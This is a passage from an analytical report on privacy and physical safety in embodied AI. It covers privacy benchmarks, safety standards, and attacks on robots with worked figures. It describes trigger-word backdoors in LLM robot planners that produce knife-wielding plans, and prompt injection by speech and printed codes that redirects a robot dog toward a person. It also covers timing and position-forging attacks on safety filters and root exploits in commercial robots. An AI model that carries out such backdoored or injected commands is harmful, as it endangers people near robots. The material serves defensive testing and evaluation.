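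ImmersedPrivacy shows that seeing a sensitive object is a separate difficulty from judging whether it is sensitive. With five objects in the scene, Gemini 3 Flash found the sensitive one in 98% of cases from text but in only 58% from images. Five human evaluators found it almost every time from the same kind of images. In a follow-up test with close-up pictures, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to notice the object in 30% to 34% of cases. Qwen3-Omni-Flash noticed it more often but then failed to call it sensitive in 28% to 38%, so better vision would help it less than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

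The next task is to judge which action suits the situation. Vacuuming an office is fine when it is empty but not during a private meeting. In EAPrivacy, the model chooses from three actions, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time. The best scores in the two benchmarks are not directly comparable because the models and the sets of actions differ. A wrong choice does not always violate privacy. In ImmersedPrivacy, some models knocked before entering an empty office, which is overly cautious but harmless.

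Shen and colleagues also tested whether a model would protect a secret while carrying out a task. For example, the model learns that someone has hidden a present on a desk, and is then told to clear the desk. In a multiple-choice version, where guessing would succeed two-thirds of the time, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting picked an acceptable action every time. When it had to write its own plan, the plan disturbed or revealed the secret item in 78% of trials. A multiple-choice test can therefore overstate how well a model would behave when it has to plan its own actions.

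The paper's abstract gives 86% as the highest violation rate, but its results table gives 98% for one version of Qwen. The rates need to be read alongside task completion, which was between 0% and 21% in that table, because many of these plans would have failed even with no secret to protect.

In ImmersedPrivacy, the model watches a video of someone hiding an item and hears them ask for it to stay private. It then chooses one or more of three actions, one of which touches the item. Wang and colleagues report a "privacy preservation rate" of 0.67 for Gemini 3 Flash, which is the share of its chosen actions that were acceptable. A model that always chose all three actions would get the same score while exposing the secret every time. The share of trials in which the model chose exactly the two acceptable actions is more informative. It was 15% for Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 14% for random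 choices and 51% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

People have to decide the right answers in a privacy test, because a simulator has no record of them as it does of an object's position. Shen and colleagues told their five raters to apply US norms. The raters largely agreed with one another. On a five-point scale of appropriateness, they differed from their own average by 0.61 points, compared with 1.32 for the closest model. Their agreement doesn't show that households in other countries would agree with them.

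Wang and colleagues reused these ratings, although the raters had read descriptions and had not seen the new scenes. The two papers also share authors. ImmersedPrivacy is useful evidence about the added difficulty of seeing and hearing, but it is therefore not an independent check on EAPrivacy's norms. Both benchmarks score a model's choices in simulated situations, so neither shows what a physical robot would do in those situations.

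### What protection costs

Data minimization means collecting and sharing only what a task needs. Xu and Ayday's results support it, especially when a robot can replace a name with a location without doing the task any worse. But its benefits can be narrow, since rounding the boxes hid some object types but not the type of room.

Limiting data can also weaken safety. Rounding the boxes reduced the collision checker's F1 from 1.000 to 0.950. The paper doesn't say how much of the loss came from missed collisions and how much from false alarms. If all of it came from missed collisions, precision would still be 1 and recall would be

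$$R = \frac{F_1}{2 - F_1} = \frac{0.95}{1.05} \approx 0.905$$

The checker would then miss almost one collision in ten. If all of it came from false alarms, the checker would miss none. A manufacturer needs to know which is true before rounding data that a safety function uses.

Processing data on the robot could avoid some of this conflict. The household robot could use exact measurements to check for collisions on board and send only rounded ones to the cloud. It would still have to share some data with a remote planner, and the map experiments show that private information can leak even when the pictures stay at home. An intruder who takes over the robot's software would also see all the data it keeps.

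Keeping data on the robot also makes remote monitoring harder. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places software updates and a fleet's privacy-sensitive data flows in the same cloud layer. If the household robot deleted every image immediately, the manufacturer could not check later whether a printed pattern had hidden a stool from the robot. A reasonable compromise would be to keep a short recording on the robot, which the owner could release after an accident.

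Protecting the training data can make a robot worse at its tasks. Peng and colleagues tested five defenses on OpenVLA, all applied after training. Adding noise to the robot's movements or rounding them made the attack less effective but sharply reduced task success. Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network while the robot works, was the best compromise. It lowered the attack's AUC from about 0.92 to 0.72, and the robot still completed 67.2% of tasks, compared with around 70% without the defense. However, someone who stole the model's files could turn this defense off.

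Differential privacy works during training instead. It limits how much any one record can change the finished model. If *D* and *D′* are two sets of training data that differ in one record, then for any set *S* of possible models, the training method *M* must satisfy

$$P[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A smaller *ε* (epsilon) means stronger privacy, and *δ* (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions. The guarantee also limits membership inference, because the true-positive rate can be at most

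$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \text{FPR} + \delta$$

Under differential privacy with *ε* = 1 and a negligible *δ*, an attack with a 1% false positive rate could identify at most 2.7% of the training set's members. Peng and colleagues identified 70.2% of the members of OpenVLA's training set at that rate, but they did not test differential privacy. Training with differential privacy usually involves adding noise, so a developer would have to measure how much precision the robot loses.

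The differential privacy guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If it protects a single recording with *ε* = 1, a household that supplied ten recordings is protected only at *ε* = 10, which is almost no protection. For home robots, one record should therefore include all the data from a household. Differential privacy in training still does not protect the maps a robot shares or the diary it picks up.

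### People who never agreed

The household robot's owner may have accepted the manufacturer's terms, but her father, a visiting child and a plumber probably have not, and they may not know the robot is recording. Under contextual integrity, the owner's consent does not determine whether information about these other people flows appropriately.

Some of these tests are also of little use to bystanders. A visitor who suspects that a company trained a model on footage of him can't run a membership test without a copy of the footage. EAPrivacy and ImmersedPrivacy include people other than the robot's owner, such as restaurant guests and museum visitors, but neither scores whether the robot tells them it is recording.

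Unlike a consent form, data minimization and on-device processing can protect people who have never heard of the robot's manufacturer. A tester could test this protection by having a volunteer visit a home where only the owner has agreed to recording, then examining what the robot stored and shared about the visitor. The volunteer would have to consent to the experiment, but the robot should have no record of that consent.

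## How is physical safety tested against an attacker?

A test of physical safety has to record where people are, how fast the robot is moving and what it is holding, as well as whether an attacker changed its behavior. A household robot's arm swing that hurts nobody in an empty kitchen could break its owner's nose if she were standing at the sink.

### Hazard, exposure and risk

A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as a boiling kettle or a fast-moving arm. Risk combines how bad the harm would be with how likely it is. Under ISO 12100, the general international standard for machine safety, that likelihood depends on people's exposure to the hazard, the chance of a dangerous event, and the chance of avoiding harm once it begins. In simplified form:

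$$\text{risk} = \text{severity} \times \text{exposure} \times P(\text{event}) \times P(\text{no escape})$$

If the robot drops a kettle, severity is high because the water is boiling. Exposure is the share of carrying time in which someone is close enough to get splashed. A toddler is less likely than an adult to jump clear.

ISO 12100 also sets an order for reducing risk. The designer first tries to remove the hazard, then adds guards and protective devices, and finally warns users about any remaining risk. For the kettle, these steps could mean a locking lid, a sensor that stops the robot when someone comes near, and a warning in the manual. The order also works well against attackers, because an intruder on the home network might deceive the sensor but can't unlock a purely mechanical lid.

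### Why failure rates do not predict attacks

Engineers rate an electronic safety function by its probability of failing dangerously in an hour. At performance level d, a common level for industrial robots, that probability is below one in a million. For a robot that works 2,000 hours a year, the expected number of failures is at most

$$10^{-6} \times 2{,}000 = 0.002 \text{ per year}$$

or one in 500 years. The figure describes things like worn relays and failed circuits. For an attack, the probability of harm is

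$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{attempt}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{success})$$

and the relay's failure rate supplies none of these terms. The first depends on people's motives. The second can be close to 1 for someone who has found a flaw, and he can use the flaw again tomorrow. The third depends on timing. If the owner is within the arm's reach for 5% of its working time, a random failure has a one in 20 chance of coinciding with her presence. An attacker who can see through the camera can simply wait for her.

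Duplicated parts also give less protection against attackers than against random failures. Two independent safety channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands will both fail on the same demand once in a million, but if they run the same software, an attacker may be able to disable both through a single flaw.

Accidents and attacks can have the same physical result. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a hostile laser pulse and an accidental reflection cause the same failure in a laser scanner. This is a good reason to test both with the same dummy and force sensor, but it doesn't make them equally likely. A tester can measure how often harm follows once an attacker has a certain kind of access, but has to estimate separately how many attackers will try, and that estimate is usually much less certain.

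### What ISO 10218 requires

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots, and its 2025 edition replaced the 2011 one. Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 covers the whole application, including the tool, workpiece and surroundings. The distinction matters because the same arm can be dangerous when it holds a knife, even if it is fairly harmless with a sponge.

The standard requires a risk assessment, protective stops and emergency stops, and specifies how reliable safety functions must be. The new edition adds requirements for cybersecurity where it affects the robot's safety. These concern an intruder who could raise the arm's speed limit, but not one who only copies video. The EU's Machinery Regulation links security to safety in a similar way.

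ISO 10218 excludes consumer products, so it does not bind the maker of the household robot. Its numerical limits are still a useful benchmark, because few other documents specify how much contact force is too much or how close a robot may come to a person.

Many of those numbers come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporates its guidance. One method, power and force limiting, allows contact but limits its force. Another, speed and separation monitoring, stops the robot before it reaches anyone.

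For force limiting, the 2016 specification sets different limits for different parts of the body. A robot may press on a hand or the chest with up to 140 newtons, about the weight of 14 kilograms, and on the face with up to 65 newtons. For a brief impact, the limit doubles for the hand and chest but not for the face. The specification also sets pressure limits, which come from a study of when 100 healthy adults began to feel pain, so they are a poor guide to what is safe for a toddler.

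The limits also assume blunt contact. Suppose the robot presses a knife against a hand with the permitted 140 newtons, along an edge 5 centimeters long and 0.1 millimeters wide. The pressure is

$$\frac{140\ \text{N}}{5\ \text{cm} \times 0.01\ \text{cm}} = 2{,}800\ \text{N/cm}^2$$

The specification's highest pressure limit for any part of the hand is 300. An arm can therefore stay within its force limit and still cause a deep cut, so an attacker who gets it to pick up a knife doesn't need to change that limit.

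### How a delay becomes a collision

Speed and separation monitoring requires the robot to keep at least this distance from a person:

$$S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

Here *v_h* is the person's speed toward the robot and *v_r* is the robot's speed toward the person. *T_r* is the time the system takes to react, *T_s* is the time the robot then takes to stop, and *S_s* is how far it travels while stopping. *C* allows for a hand or arm that gets past the sensor before the sensor detects it. *Z_d* and *Z_r* allow for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

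Suppose the person walks at 1.6 meters a second, the speed the specification assumes when nothing measures it. The robot moves at 1.0 meter a second, reacts in 0.1 seconds, and needs 0.3 seconds and 0.15 meters to stop. With the three allowances set to zero for simplicity, the required distance is

$$S = 1.6(0.1 + 0.3) + 1.0(0.1) + 0.15 = 0.89\ \text{m}$$

An attacker who floods the network now delays the sensor data by 0.2 seconds without the system noticing. The real reaction time is 0.3 seconds, so the distance should be

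$$S = 1.6(0.3 + 0.3) + 1.0(0.3) + 0.15 = 1.41\ \text{m}$$

The robot still uses a gap of 0.89 meters. By the time it starts braking, it and the person have closed 0.78 meters of that gap, leaving 0.11 meters. If the robot slows steadily, they collide about 0.04 seconds later, with the robot still moving at 0.85 meters a second. The attacker has caused a collision through a timing attack, without forging a position or a command.

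ISO/TS 15066 also provides a simple way to estimate the force. It treats the body as a spring with stiffness *k*, so that

$$F = v\sqrt{\mu k}, \qquad \frac{1}{\mu} = \frac{1}{m_{\text{body}}} + \frac{1}{m_{\text{robot}}}$$

where *v* is the speed at which the two come together. For the chest, the specification uses a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per meter and a mass of 40 kilograms. If the robot's effective moving mass is 10 kilograms, the combined speed of 2.45 meters a second gives about 1,100 newtons, nearly four times the 280 allowed for a brief impact. The model is crude at such speeds, but the margin is large.

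At these speeds, each extra millisecond of undetected delay reduces the separation by 2.6 millimeters. A tester can therefore add delay in small steps and measure the smallest real distance between the robot and a moving dummy. The robot should also check the age of its data. If it stops whenever a reading is more than 0.1 seconds old, a longer delay causes a stop instead of a collision. An attacker could still exploit those stops, as Steinberg and Gal did with false alarms, and the check fails if the attacker can change the robot's clock.

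### What counts as an unsafe outcome

Researchers measure physical safety in at least five ways, which can disagree about the same run.

| Measure | What the tester records | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Whether the robot hits a person or object | Easy to verify | Counts a light brush and a hard blow alike |
| Contact force | Peak force and pressure on an instrumented dummy | Closest to injury | Needs real hardware or an accurate contact model |
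| Violated safety condition | Whether the robot breaks a limit on speed, distance or area | Detects danger before contact | Can miss any danger the rule leaves out |
| Near miss | The smallest distance, or the shortest time to a collision | Provides useful data even when nobody gets hit | Depends on where the tester draws the line |
| AI judge's rating | Whether a model considers the plan dangerous | Can cover thousands of plans cheaply | Does not measure force or distance |

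Suppose the household robot carries a cup to the table and its elbow passes 5 centimeters from a child's head at 1 meter a second. This near miss involves no contact, but it violates any sensible minimum distance. An AI judge would probably rate the plan safe, because carrying a cup to a table sounds harmless.

Collision counts also require many trials. If a robot completes 100 independent runs under attack without a collision, the true collision rate could still be as high as 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. The robot's smallest distance from an obstacle in each run gives the tester more information, especially when compared with the same measurement from runs without an attack.

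Surveys often describe the possible consequences of attacks without measuring them. In *Safety in Embodied AI*, Li and colleagues list collision risk among the real-world dangers of attacks on planning and physical injury risk among those of attacks on action, but these labels are not injury rates.

### Judging plans and running them

*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) tested a backdoor in robot planners by examining written plans and then running some plans in a simulator. The planner was a general-purpose LLM on a server. Each robot adapted it to a particular job, such as kitchen work, with a soft prompt, which is a small set of learned numbers that accompanies every request.

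In Liu and colleagues' scheme, the attacker could not change the LLM or the robot's hardware, but entered through the supply chain, either by supplying poisoned data for training the soft prompt or by taking part in the training. A trigger word in a later request then made the LLM write a harmful plan.

In the planning test, the attack counted as successful only if the plan contained every harmful step. Across seven LLMs, each tested with two trigger words, the success rate was between 97.3% and 100%. Requests without a trigger produced plans free of the harmful behavior at least 99.4% of the time. All seven models were openly available and had at most about 8 billion parameters, so the results don't establish how a large commercial model would respond.

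The study also measured how often ordinary words set off the backdoor by accident. When the researchers chose ten triggers by older methods, other words activated the harmful plan up to 71.6% of the time, compared with 2.5% when they used their own method. A low rate helps an attacker because it makes the backdoor harder to discover, but even at 2.5%, an innocent remark by someone in the household could make the robot fetch a knife when no attacker is around.

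For the execution test, Al Nahian and colleagues used VirtualHome, a household simulator that checks whether a plan leaves the home in the intended state. They ran six tasks, such as reading a book, on five of the models. With the backdoor but no trigger word, every model's average success was slightly higher than without the backdoor (70.7% compared with 68.8% for Llama-2-7B).

Success rates on some individual tasks changed greatly, which the averages don't show. Llama-2's success rate fell from 91.4% to 69.9% at reading a book and from 96.9% to 61.5% at working on a computer, but rose from 4.7% to 50.8% at watching television. A buyer who tested each task separately might have noticed a difference, although ordinary retraining can also shift results.

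These simulator rates cover only requests without the trigger, so they are evidence that the backdoored planner could still do its normal work. The 97.3% to 100% figures are planning-stage rates, and there is no matching rate for how often harmful plans would succeed when executed.

*Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) comes closer to measuring physical harm because it reports trials on real arms. Its model turns camera images directly into movements, and the triggers are common workplace objects. On an xArm 6 arm, the attack succeeded in up to 10 of 10 trials, and the backdoored model completed its tasks in up to 10 of 10 trials without the trigger.

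The harm in the reported tasks was a dropped object, such as a screw. Ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate as low as 74%, and the "up to" figure is for the best condition. Even so, the study documents repeated physical execution, which a percentage of written plans cannot show. To test for injury, the researchers would have to use a heavier object and place a dummy's foot under it.

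A judge can also work as a defense by reading each plan before the robot moves. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) builds one from an LLM and tests several versions on harmless plans and on malicious plans that hide the harmful behavior to varying degrees. According to Popular Science's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*, the judge considers each action along with the earlier ones. Throwing away a cardboard box, for example, is harmless unless the robot put someone's medicine in it a few steps before.

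Shiqi Zhang, one of the researchers, told Popular Science that the system was "reasonably accurate." It is unclear from that description how often the judge misses dangerous plans or how often it blocks harmless ones, and both matter for a home robot. The judge remembers earlier steps, which is a clear improvement over judging each action alone. But like any plan checker, it is only as reliable as its information about the scene.

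### Two demonstrations on real robots

The same team presented its attack and its defense at the 2026 International Conference on Intelligent Robots and Systems (IROS). For the attack, the team mounted a UR5e arm with a gripper on a wheeled Segway base and added an overhead depth camera. The table held toy fruit, a cutting board, a toy knife and a toy hand. Someone asked the robot for an apple and included the trigger word. The robot put the apple on the board, picked up the toy knife and moved it against the toy hand.

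*Demo Videos of MuTRAP*, the project's website, has one video of the real robot following a malicious plan and one of it following a harmless plan. The safeguards were toy props and a controlled laboratory. The videos are good evidence that a real arm can carry out a malicious plan, but this was a demonstration without counted trials, so it cannot supply a success rate. A toy knife also cannot show how deeply a real one would cut, so the paper's remark that the threat "can be fatal" goes beyond the demonstration.

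The test robot was an arm on wheels, and the success rate near 100% came from written plans by seven language models. Some press accounts blurred this distinction. *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario* (Koetsier, 2026), for example, presents the test as a warning about humanoids and reports the rate as applying across "various robot models."

The paper's attacker has to supply training data or help train the soft prompt, and the trigger word then has to reach the robot. That is more than Adnan Siraj Rakin, another of the researchers, described to Gadget in *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous*. He said an attacker needs no access to the LLM, only knowledge of the application and the model's architecture. His example of a robot company that buys a model from an outside specialist would meet the training requirement, but it would not get the trigger word to the robot.

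In the second demonstration, at the Black Hat USA 2026 security conference, a team called BT6 showed attacks on the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. In *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, Antipov (2026) reports that the team controlled the robot with versions 1.6 and 2.0 of Google's Gemini Robotics-ER model. The attackers used only the robot's camera and microphone, without stealing passwords or changing its software.

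In one test, speech near the robot became part of the input the model used to choose its behavior. BT6 compared the robot's actions before, during and after the speech, which is a reasonable baseline. In another, the robot read a printed code containing an instruction to run up to a person and jump. The article's text reports only that the robot's behavior changed noticeably, although the Russian headline says it attacked a person. Antipov doesn't report the number of trials, any contact measurements or how the team protected the people nearby, so his account documents only a demonstration.

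BT6 also reported that the Go2 has a command to turn off obstacle avoidance, and concluded that combining different assigned roles could disable object detection. If the model or anyone who influences it can use that command, obstacle avoidance offers little protection against them. This finding may matter more than the jump because it concerns the safeguard that would have stopped the robot from hitting someone.

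### What a control barrier function guarantees

A control barrier function (CBF) is a mathematical limit on how quickly a machine may approach a dangerous state. The engineer defines a function *h*(*x*) of the machine's state *x* that is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the boundary. For distance from a person, it could be

$$h = d - d_{\min}$$

where *d* is the current distance and *d*_min is the smallest one allowed. The controller then permits only commands that satisfy

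$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h$$

with *γ* a positive constant. The closer the robot is to the boundary, the more slowly it may approach it. If the person stands still, *d*_min is 0.5 meters and *γ* is 2 per second, the robot may approach at up to 1 meter a second from 1 meter away. At 0.6 meters it may approach at only 0.2, and at 0.5 it may not approach at all.

In practice, the CBF works as a filter between the learned model and the motors. It changes the model's command as little as possible:

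$$u^* = \arg\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{model}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h$$

The filter passes safe commands through unchanged and replaces a dangerous command with the nearest one that obeys the limit. It does not need to identify the cause of the danger, which could be a mistake, a backdoor or a sign on the wall.

If the robot starts in the safe region and always meets the condition, it stays there, because

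$$h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\gamma t}$$

The proof holds only if the state information is accurate, the description of how the robot responds to commands is correct, the motors can deliver the chosen movement, and the calculation finishes in time. An attacker who violates any of these conditions can make the proof irrelevant even if its mathematics is correct.

A moving person is a difficulty even without an attacker. If she walks toward the robot at 1.6 meters a second, the same condition becomes

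$$v_r \le 2(d - 0.5) - 1.6$$

and the robot has to back away once she is within 1.3 meters. With a wall behind it, no permitted command may exist. The guarantee then fails, and the engineer needs another rule, such as stopping completely and keeping contact forces low.

False positions weaken the guarantee directly. Suppose an attacker makes the person appear *b* meters farther away than she is. The filter keeps the reported distance at or above *d*_min, so the real distance can be as small as

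$$d \ge d_{\min} - b$$

If a robot must keep a distance of at least 0.5 meters, an error of 0.4 meters in the measured distance lets it come within 10 centimeters, and an error of 0.5 meters permits contact. The engineer can add a margin for ordinary sensor noise, but a margin of 5 centimeters does not stop an attacker who can choose the size of the error.

Feng and colleagues propose measuring a robot's controllability by how often it satisfies its CBFs and how quickly its hardware safety interlocks respond. A robot under attack could calculate CBF satisfaction from forged positions and report 100% while pushing somebody over. The tester should therefore recalculate *h* from independent measurements, such as those from a motion-capture system that the attacker cannot reach.

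The function also covers only the dangers that someone has written into it. A rule about distance is the same whether the cup contains water or hot oil. Engineers could require more space around hot liquids, but the robot would then have to identify the liquid as hot, which again raises the problem of whether its information can be trusted.

### Why the safety controller needs its own inputs

An independent safety controller is a separate computer that monitors the robot and can stop it regardless of the main computer's commands. It might cut power to the motors if a joint moves faster than a fixed limit. Its software can be short enough for engineers to check thoroughly, unlike a VLA with billions of parameters.

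If the controller is truly separate, it can enforce its limits even when an attacker has taken over the model, the planner and the middleware. It still has to be able to trust several things:

- the sensors that measure speed and detect people
- its own settings, including the limits
- its clock, which it uses to recognize old data
- the connection that removes power or applies the brakes

Sharing any of these with the main computer gives an attacker a way around the separation. For example, two computers that use the same camera can both miss the same person. A speed limit that the phone app can change is only as secure as the owner's account.

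To test the separation, the tester should assume that the attacker already controls the main computer, then try to exceed the speed limit, change the settings and block a stop from there. The tester should also disconnect each safety sensor in turn to see whether the robot stops or keeps operating as if the last reading were still current. The useful results are the longest stopping time and the highest contact force, because an average would hide a single run that could injure someone.

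Feng and colleagues also recommend measuring how often a robot recovers after testers deliberately cause a fault, and how long recovery takes. They treat recovery separately from resisting the fault because physical actions are often irreversible. The household robot can't undo a spill of hot water the way a computer can restore a deleted file. Recovery tests therefore need to record what happened to people and objects before the robot regained control.

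A controller that limits speed and force would not necessarily have protected the toy hand at IROS, because an arm can bring a knife to a hand slowly and gently. To prevent that, the controller would have to reliably detect both the blade and the hand, or the designer could return to the first step in ISO 12100 and keep sharp knives out of the arm's reach.

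## What do flaws found in robots on sale show?

Researchers have taken over commercial robots without having to fool a learned model. Between December 2025 and August 2026, they published flaws in three walking robots: Unitree's G1 humanoid, its four-legged Go2, and the Vision 60, a four-legged robot made by the American company Ghost Robotics and used by armed forces and security teams. Nearly all of these flaws are in the Bluetooth links, Wi-Fi networks, phone apps and cloud accounts used with the robots.

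### Four sets of flaws

On August 27, 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two flaws in the G1 EDU, which Unitree sells separately from the ordinary G1. Each can give an attacker root access, or unrestricted control, on the computer that runs the robot's motors, camera and speaker. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that an attacker can use either flaw without the other. The first requires a network connection to the robot, while the second requires being within Bluetooth range but not pairing with the robot. Хакер's Russian news article *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) reports that Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots.

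The Bluetooth attack relied on a Unitree cloud service that gave a robot's secret key to anyone with a Unitree account. Much like DJI's servers in the Romo case, the service checked that the account was valid but not that the robot belonged to the account holder. Unitree added the missing check in July 2026, so an attacker who doesn't already have the key now needs the owner's account. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that firmware released on September 1 should also block the attack, but Laflamme has not verified this.

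Laflamme also showed that a compromised G1 could attack another one automatically. Suppose a compromised robot comes within range of *n* others before someone repairs it, and takes over each with probability *p*. The attack then spreads from robot to robot in growing numbers only if

$$np > 1$$

Laflamme's test used two robots in one room, so *n* was 1 and the condition could not hold even if the attack always worked. In a warehouse with 20 other robots in range, any *p* above 5% would meet the condition. The test therefore shows that the attack can pass between robots, but not how far it would spread.

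*Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes Laflamme's list of what root access could allow, including spying on people, replacing the robot's onboard AI models, and turning off collision detection on a machine that weighs about 40 kilograms. The reported demonstrations ended with control of the computer and did not cause a collision.

Laflamme had already published two flaws in the Go2 in February 2026, with fellow researcher Ruikai Peng. One of them, described in *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026), let an attacker on the robot's network run code as root without logging in. When Unitree asked the pair to try this on newer firmware, the attack failed because the update had hidden the message channels they used. But the update had not fixed the faulty code, and later that day they reached it by altering ready-made actions stored in the robot's phone app.

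In both Go2 demonstrations, the attacker's code ran when someone pressed a combination of buttons on the handheld controller. The code could therefore stay inactive on the robot until then, rather like a backdoor in a VLA, although nobody had tampered with a model. Unitree released a patch for the app flaw on February 24, almost four months after receiving the evidence. Laflamme expects the network flaw to remain in the EDU version because of that version's purpose. Developers presumably buy it for direct access to the robot's programs, and the flaw is hard to separate from that access.

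Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) examined the Go2 more broadly in *Beyond Model Jailbreak*. They recorded its wireless traffic, analyzed its phone app, tested its cloud service and probed its hardware ports, and reported ten flaws. The abstract lists nine kinds of flaw, including keys written into the software, leaked Wi-Fi passwords, weak checks on who owns a robot, and unrestricted access to firmware. Only one of the nine concerns the language model, whose safety rules did not hold consistently across languages.

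Huang and colleagues chose the Go2 partly because it is affordable, widely used and open enough to study. They argue that its weaknesses reflect problems shared across the industry. That may be true, but a study of one robot cannot establish it, and the Go2's affordability, wide use and openness may make it unusual.

*Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), describes three flaws in the robot. The first is a missing login, which lets anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi watch its cameras, steer it, manage its sensors and send commands, including the emergency stop. The second lets an attacker with a modified app join a live session unnoticed, see the video and partly control the robot. The third lets an attacker on the local network disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control.

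Adding a login would repair the first flaw, although the emergency stop should still work without one.

The table classifies the flaws by entry point, using Liu and colleagues' scheme.

| Flaw | Entry point | Objectives at risk | Reported result | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1, network | Middleware, network and cloud | All five | Root access | Not confirmed |
| G1, Bluetooth | Middleware, network and cloud | All five | Root access, and spread to a second robot | Cloud service fixed; firmware not verified |
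| Go2, network | Middleware, network and cloud | All five | Root access | Likely to remain open in the EDU version |
| Go2, phone app | Owner's instructions | All five | Attacker's code runs on the robot | Patch released in February 2026 |
| Go2, ten-flaw study | Mostly networks, apps and cloud | All five across the set | Control of the robot and access to its data | Not established |
| Vision 60, missing login | Middleware, network and cloud | All five | Full access, with no trial counts | None reported |
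| Vision 60, extra session | Middleware, network and cloud | Mainly confidentiality, privacy and integrity | Video and partial control, with no trial counts | None reported |
| Vision 60, interception | Middleware, network and cloud | Mainly integrity, availability and safety | Operator locked out, with no trial counts | None reported |

The objectives column distinguishes these flaws poorly, because an attacker with root access can try to compromise any objective. A tester who gains root access still needs to measure each loss separately. For example, the tester may know that an intruder can turn off collision detection without knowing how hard the robot would then hit someone.

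### How CVSS scores a flaw

Security advisories usually rate severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, an international association of security teams. Scores run from 0 to 10, with 7.0 to 8.9 counting as high and 9.0 or more as critical. In version 4.0, released in 2023, the base score depends on eleven ratings. Five describe how difficult the attack is, three describe the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability in the flawed system, and three describe the same losses in other systems.

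CVSS 4.0 rates each loss as high, low or none. It sorts each combination of ratings into a group, takes the group's score from a table based on expert comparisons, and then makes small adjustments within the group.

The Vision 60's missing login has the number CVE-2026-12989 in the public list of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). INCIBE rated it as follows:

| What CVSS rates | INCIBE's rating | What it means here |
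|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker must be | Adjacent | On the robot's own Wi-Fi network |
| Complexity of the attack | Low | No security measure to get around |
| Special conditions | None | The attack does not depend on an unusual setup |
| Account needed | None | No login |
| Action by a user | None | The operator doesn't have to make a mistake |
| Confidentiality, integrity and availability of the robot | High for all three | An intruder can see, change or stop what the robot does |
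| Confidentiality, integrity and availability of other systems | None for all three | No recorded effect beyond the robot |

In CVSS's abbreviated notation, with each group in the same order as the table, the result is

$$\text{score}(\underbrace{A, L, N, N, N}_{\text{difficulty}};\ \underbrace{H, H, H}_{\text{robot}};\ \underbrace{N, N, N}_{\text{other systems}}) = 8.7$$

The score depends only on these ratings, so an office printer with the same ratings would also get 8.7. None of the eleven ratings covers the robot's weight, its speed, or whether it works in an empty field or a crowded corridor.

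The base score also doesn't rate privacy separately, so footage of a soldier's medical treatment and a stolen configuration file could both count as a high loss of confidentiality. The availability rating doesn't account for the task's deadline either.

The base score also simplifies the attacker's position by assuming that the attacker is already on the network. It therefore doesn't account for an operator protecting the robot's Wi-Fi with a strong password, which could make the missing login much harder to exploit.

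Version 4.0 covers safety in two places. One is an optional rating that marks possible injury as negligible or present, using IEC 61508 categories. It does not change the score. INCIBE's record for CVE-2026-12989 leaves this rating undefined, as well as an optional rating of how well the system can recover.

The second place is the adjustments an operator can make for its own site. An operator who expects people to work near the Vision 60 can mark a loss of integrity beyond the robot as a danger to human safety. This raises the flaw's score from 8.7 (high) to about 9.7 (critical). Leaving the decision to operators makes sense because they know where the robot will work, but a manager who sorts repairs by the published score will not see the higher one.

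Even the ratings for the three older objectives can be questionable. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* describes a Bluetooth flaw in the G1 that has the same ratings as the Vision 60's extra-session flaw, and both score 7.7. The G1 flaw gives an attacker root access, while the Vision 60 flaw gives an attacker video and partial control without disconnecting the operator. INCIBE rates the Vision 60's loss of availability as high, although a lower rating seems to fit its own description better.

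VulnCheck also lists no effect on other systems, although one G1 attacked another in Laflamme's test. This is defensible because the second G1 has the same flaw, so CVSS can treat it as another vulnerable system. However, the score for one robot therefore leaves out the danger to a whole fleet.

Scores from different CVSS versions are not directly comparable. ICS-CSIRT's *CVE-2025-41108* (2025) scores an earlier Vision 60 flaw at 9.8 under version 3, but that doesn't mean Ghost Robotics' newer flaws are milder. GCVE's *CVE-2025-41108* (2025) includes the version 4.0 ratings for the same flaw, which again leave safety undefined.

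The text of an advisory can describe risks to people that its base score leaves out. For example, *CVE-2025-35027*, a record of a Bluetooth flaw in several Unitree robots, warns that compromised machines can endanger the lives and health of operators and bystanders. A person can act on that warning, but software that ranks flaws only by base score will not use it.

In 2018, Mayoral-Vilches and other researchers proposed the Robot Vulnerability Scoring System (RVSS) to address such gaps. It added a physical safety rating that affects the score to CVSS version 3, and distinguished danger to people from damage to the surroundings. It also considered effects on later parts of the robot, flaws in third-party software, and how long a flaw had been public. *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, which announced an early catalogue of robot flaws, also calls for a severity measure designed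 for robots.

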